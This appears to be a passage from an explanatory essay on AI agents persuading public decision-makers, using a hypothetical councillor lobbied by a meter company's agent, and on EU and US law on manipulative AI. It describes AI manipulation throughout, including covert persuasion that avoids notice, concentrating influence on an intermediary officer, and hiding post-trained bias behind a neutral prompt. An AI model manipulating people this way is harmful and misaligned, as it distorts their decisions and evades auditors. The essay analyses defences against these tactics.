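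**Secret ballots** make promises and threats harder to enforce. If the meter company offers Councillor Reyes $10,000 for her vote, she can take the money and vote no. The company could instead offer to pay her only if the contract passes. But if each of the other eight councillors has a 40% chance of voting yes, her vote decides the outcome 23% of the time, so voting yes raises her expected payment by only about $2,300. Residents couldn't see how she voted either, so secrecy suits a jury or a hiring panel better than an elected council. Secrecy also doesn't stop the agent from persuading her, and the AI players in *Agent Island* formed alliances even though they voted in secret.

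**Waiting periods** rely on persuasion fading over time. Judging by the UK experiments, a month's wait would remove more than half of a conversation's effect, provided the agent couldn't contact Councillor Reyes again the night before the vote. The wait also gives opponents time to check the agent's claims and commission their own studies. But the delay can be serious when the decision concerns a flood or a broken bridge. Councillors may also forget accurate information, so the council would need to keep a written record.

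**Advisers from different developers** protect against the capture of one shared source. When all nine councillors consulted the same adviser, an agent that controlled it could raise the contract's chance of passing from 37% to 90%. If three independent advisers each serve three councillors instead, with the same habits as before, the contract passes 31% of the time, and an agent that controls one adviser can raise this only to 49%.

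The advisers may still not be independent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes, and all three might read the same misleading document from the meter company. The council would also have to pay for three services, secure each one, and work out why they disagree.

**Separating the people who talk to an agent from those who decide** stops sympathy and obligation from building up over time. A procurement officer could question the meter company's agent and give councillors a written comparison of the bids, so Councillor Reyes would never have the company's assistant answering her letters for months. But the officer's summary could sway all nine votes, which would give the agent a good reason to concentrate on the officer. Letting rival bidders see and correct the summary would reduce that risk. Councillors would also lose the chance to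 ask questions themselves, which is sometimes how people discover that a confident answer is wrong.

### What does EU law ban?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulation by AI, but a regulator has to establish several things:

1. The system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These materially distorted people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
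3. People made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A separate part of the Article covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

The third condition is hard to prove for any one person. In the book experiment, persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. Assuming it deterred nobody from choosing one, about 56% of those who chose a sponsored book did so because of the persuasion. When the chatbot tried to avoid notice, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and the same assumption gives a figure of 34%. Someone in that group who chose a sponsored book would probably have done so anyway, so subtler manipulation would be harder to prove. The ban also covers effects on groups, which would let a regulator rely on comparisons like these.

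The condition on harm excludes much more. A disappointing novel does no significant harm, and a slightly overpriced parking contract might not either. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society. They also note that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to test whether a model can cause it. Pre-release tests therefore measure smaller effects, and someone has to judge whether these would lead to serious harm outside the laboratory.

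The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models applies earlier in the process. It treats harmful manipulation as one of the large-scale risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce. A company that signs the code therefore commits to doing this even if its own safety framework doesn't track manipulation. But the code also defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, so a developer could pay too little attention to a model that tries to manipulate people and usually fails.

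Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Labels of this kind made no detectable difference in the UK experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots. Those rules require adverts to state who sponsored them and, if they were targeted using personal data, how the targets were chosen.

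### What do US states require?

California passed the first US law requiring businesses to disclose chatbots' identities, according to Shi. The law, SB 1001, applies when someone uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the bot is a bot. The law wouldn't cover an agent that secretly lobbied Councillor Reyes to oppose a ban on AI letters, because the agent would be neither selling something nor trying to influence a vote in an election.

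Some states also regulate AI-generated political adverts, often by requiring a label. These laws mostly target fabricated images and recordings, such as a fake video of a candidate. A campaign's texting agent could say it is an AI, state only accurate facts and leave out everything that counts against its candidate without breaking either kind of rule.

The EU's ban on manipulative AI largely doesn't cover truthful but one-sided persuasion, provided it doesn't deceive people or impair their judgement. Lawmakers have good reason not to ban such persuasion, because the ban would also cover most speeches, adverts and lobbying by humans. Competition law has a similar gap when AI sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

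Requiring operators to disclose what they have told an AI to achieve would interfere less with speech than a ban. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because an operator could lie about its aims. Auditors would need to look beyond the written instructions, since an operator can also use post-training to make a model favour one side while keeping the disclosed prompt neutral.
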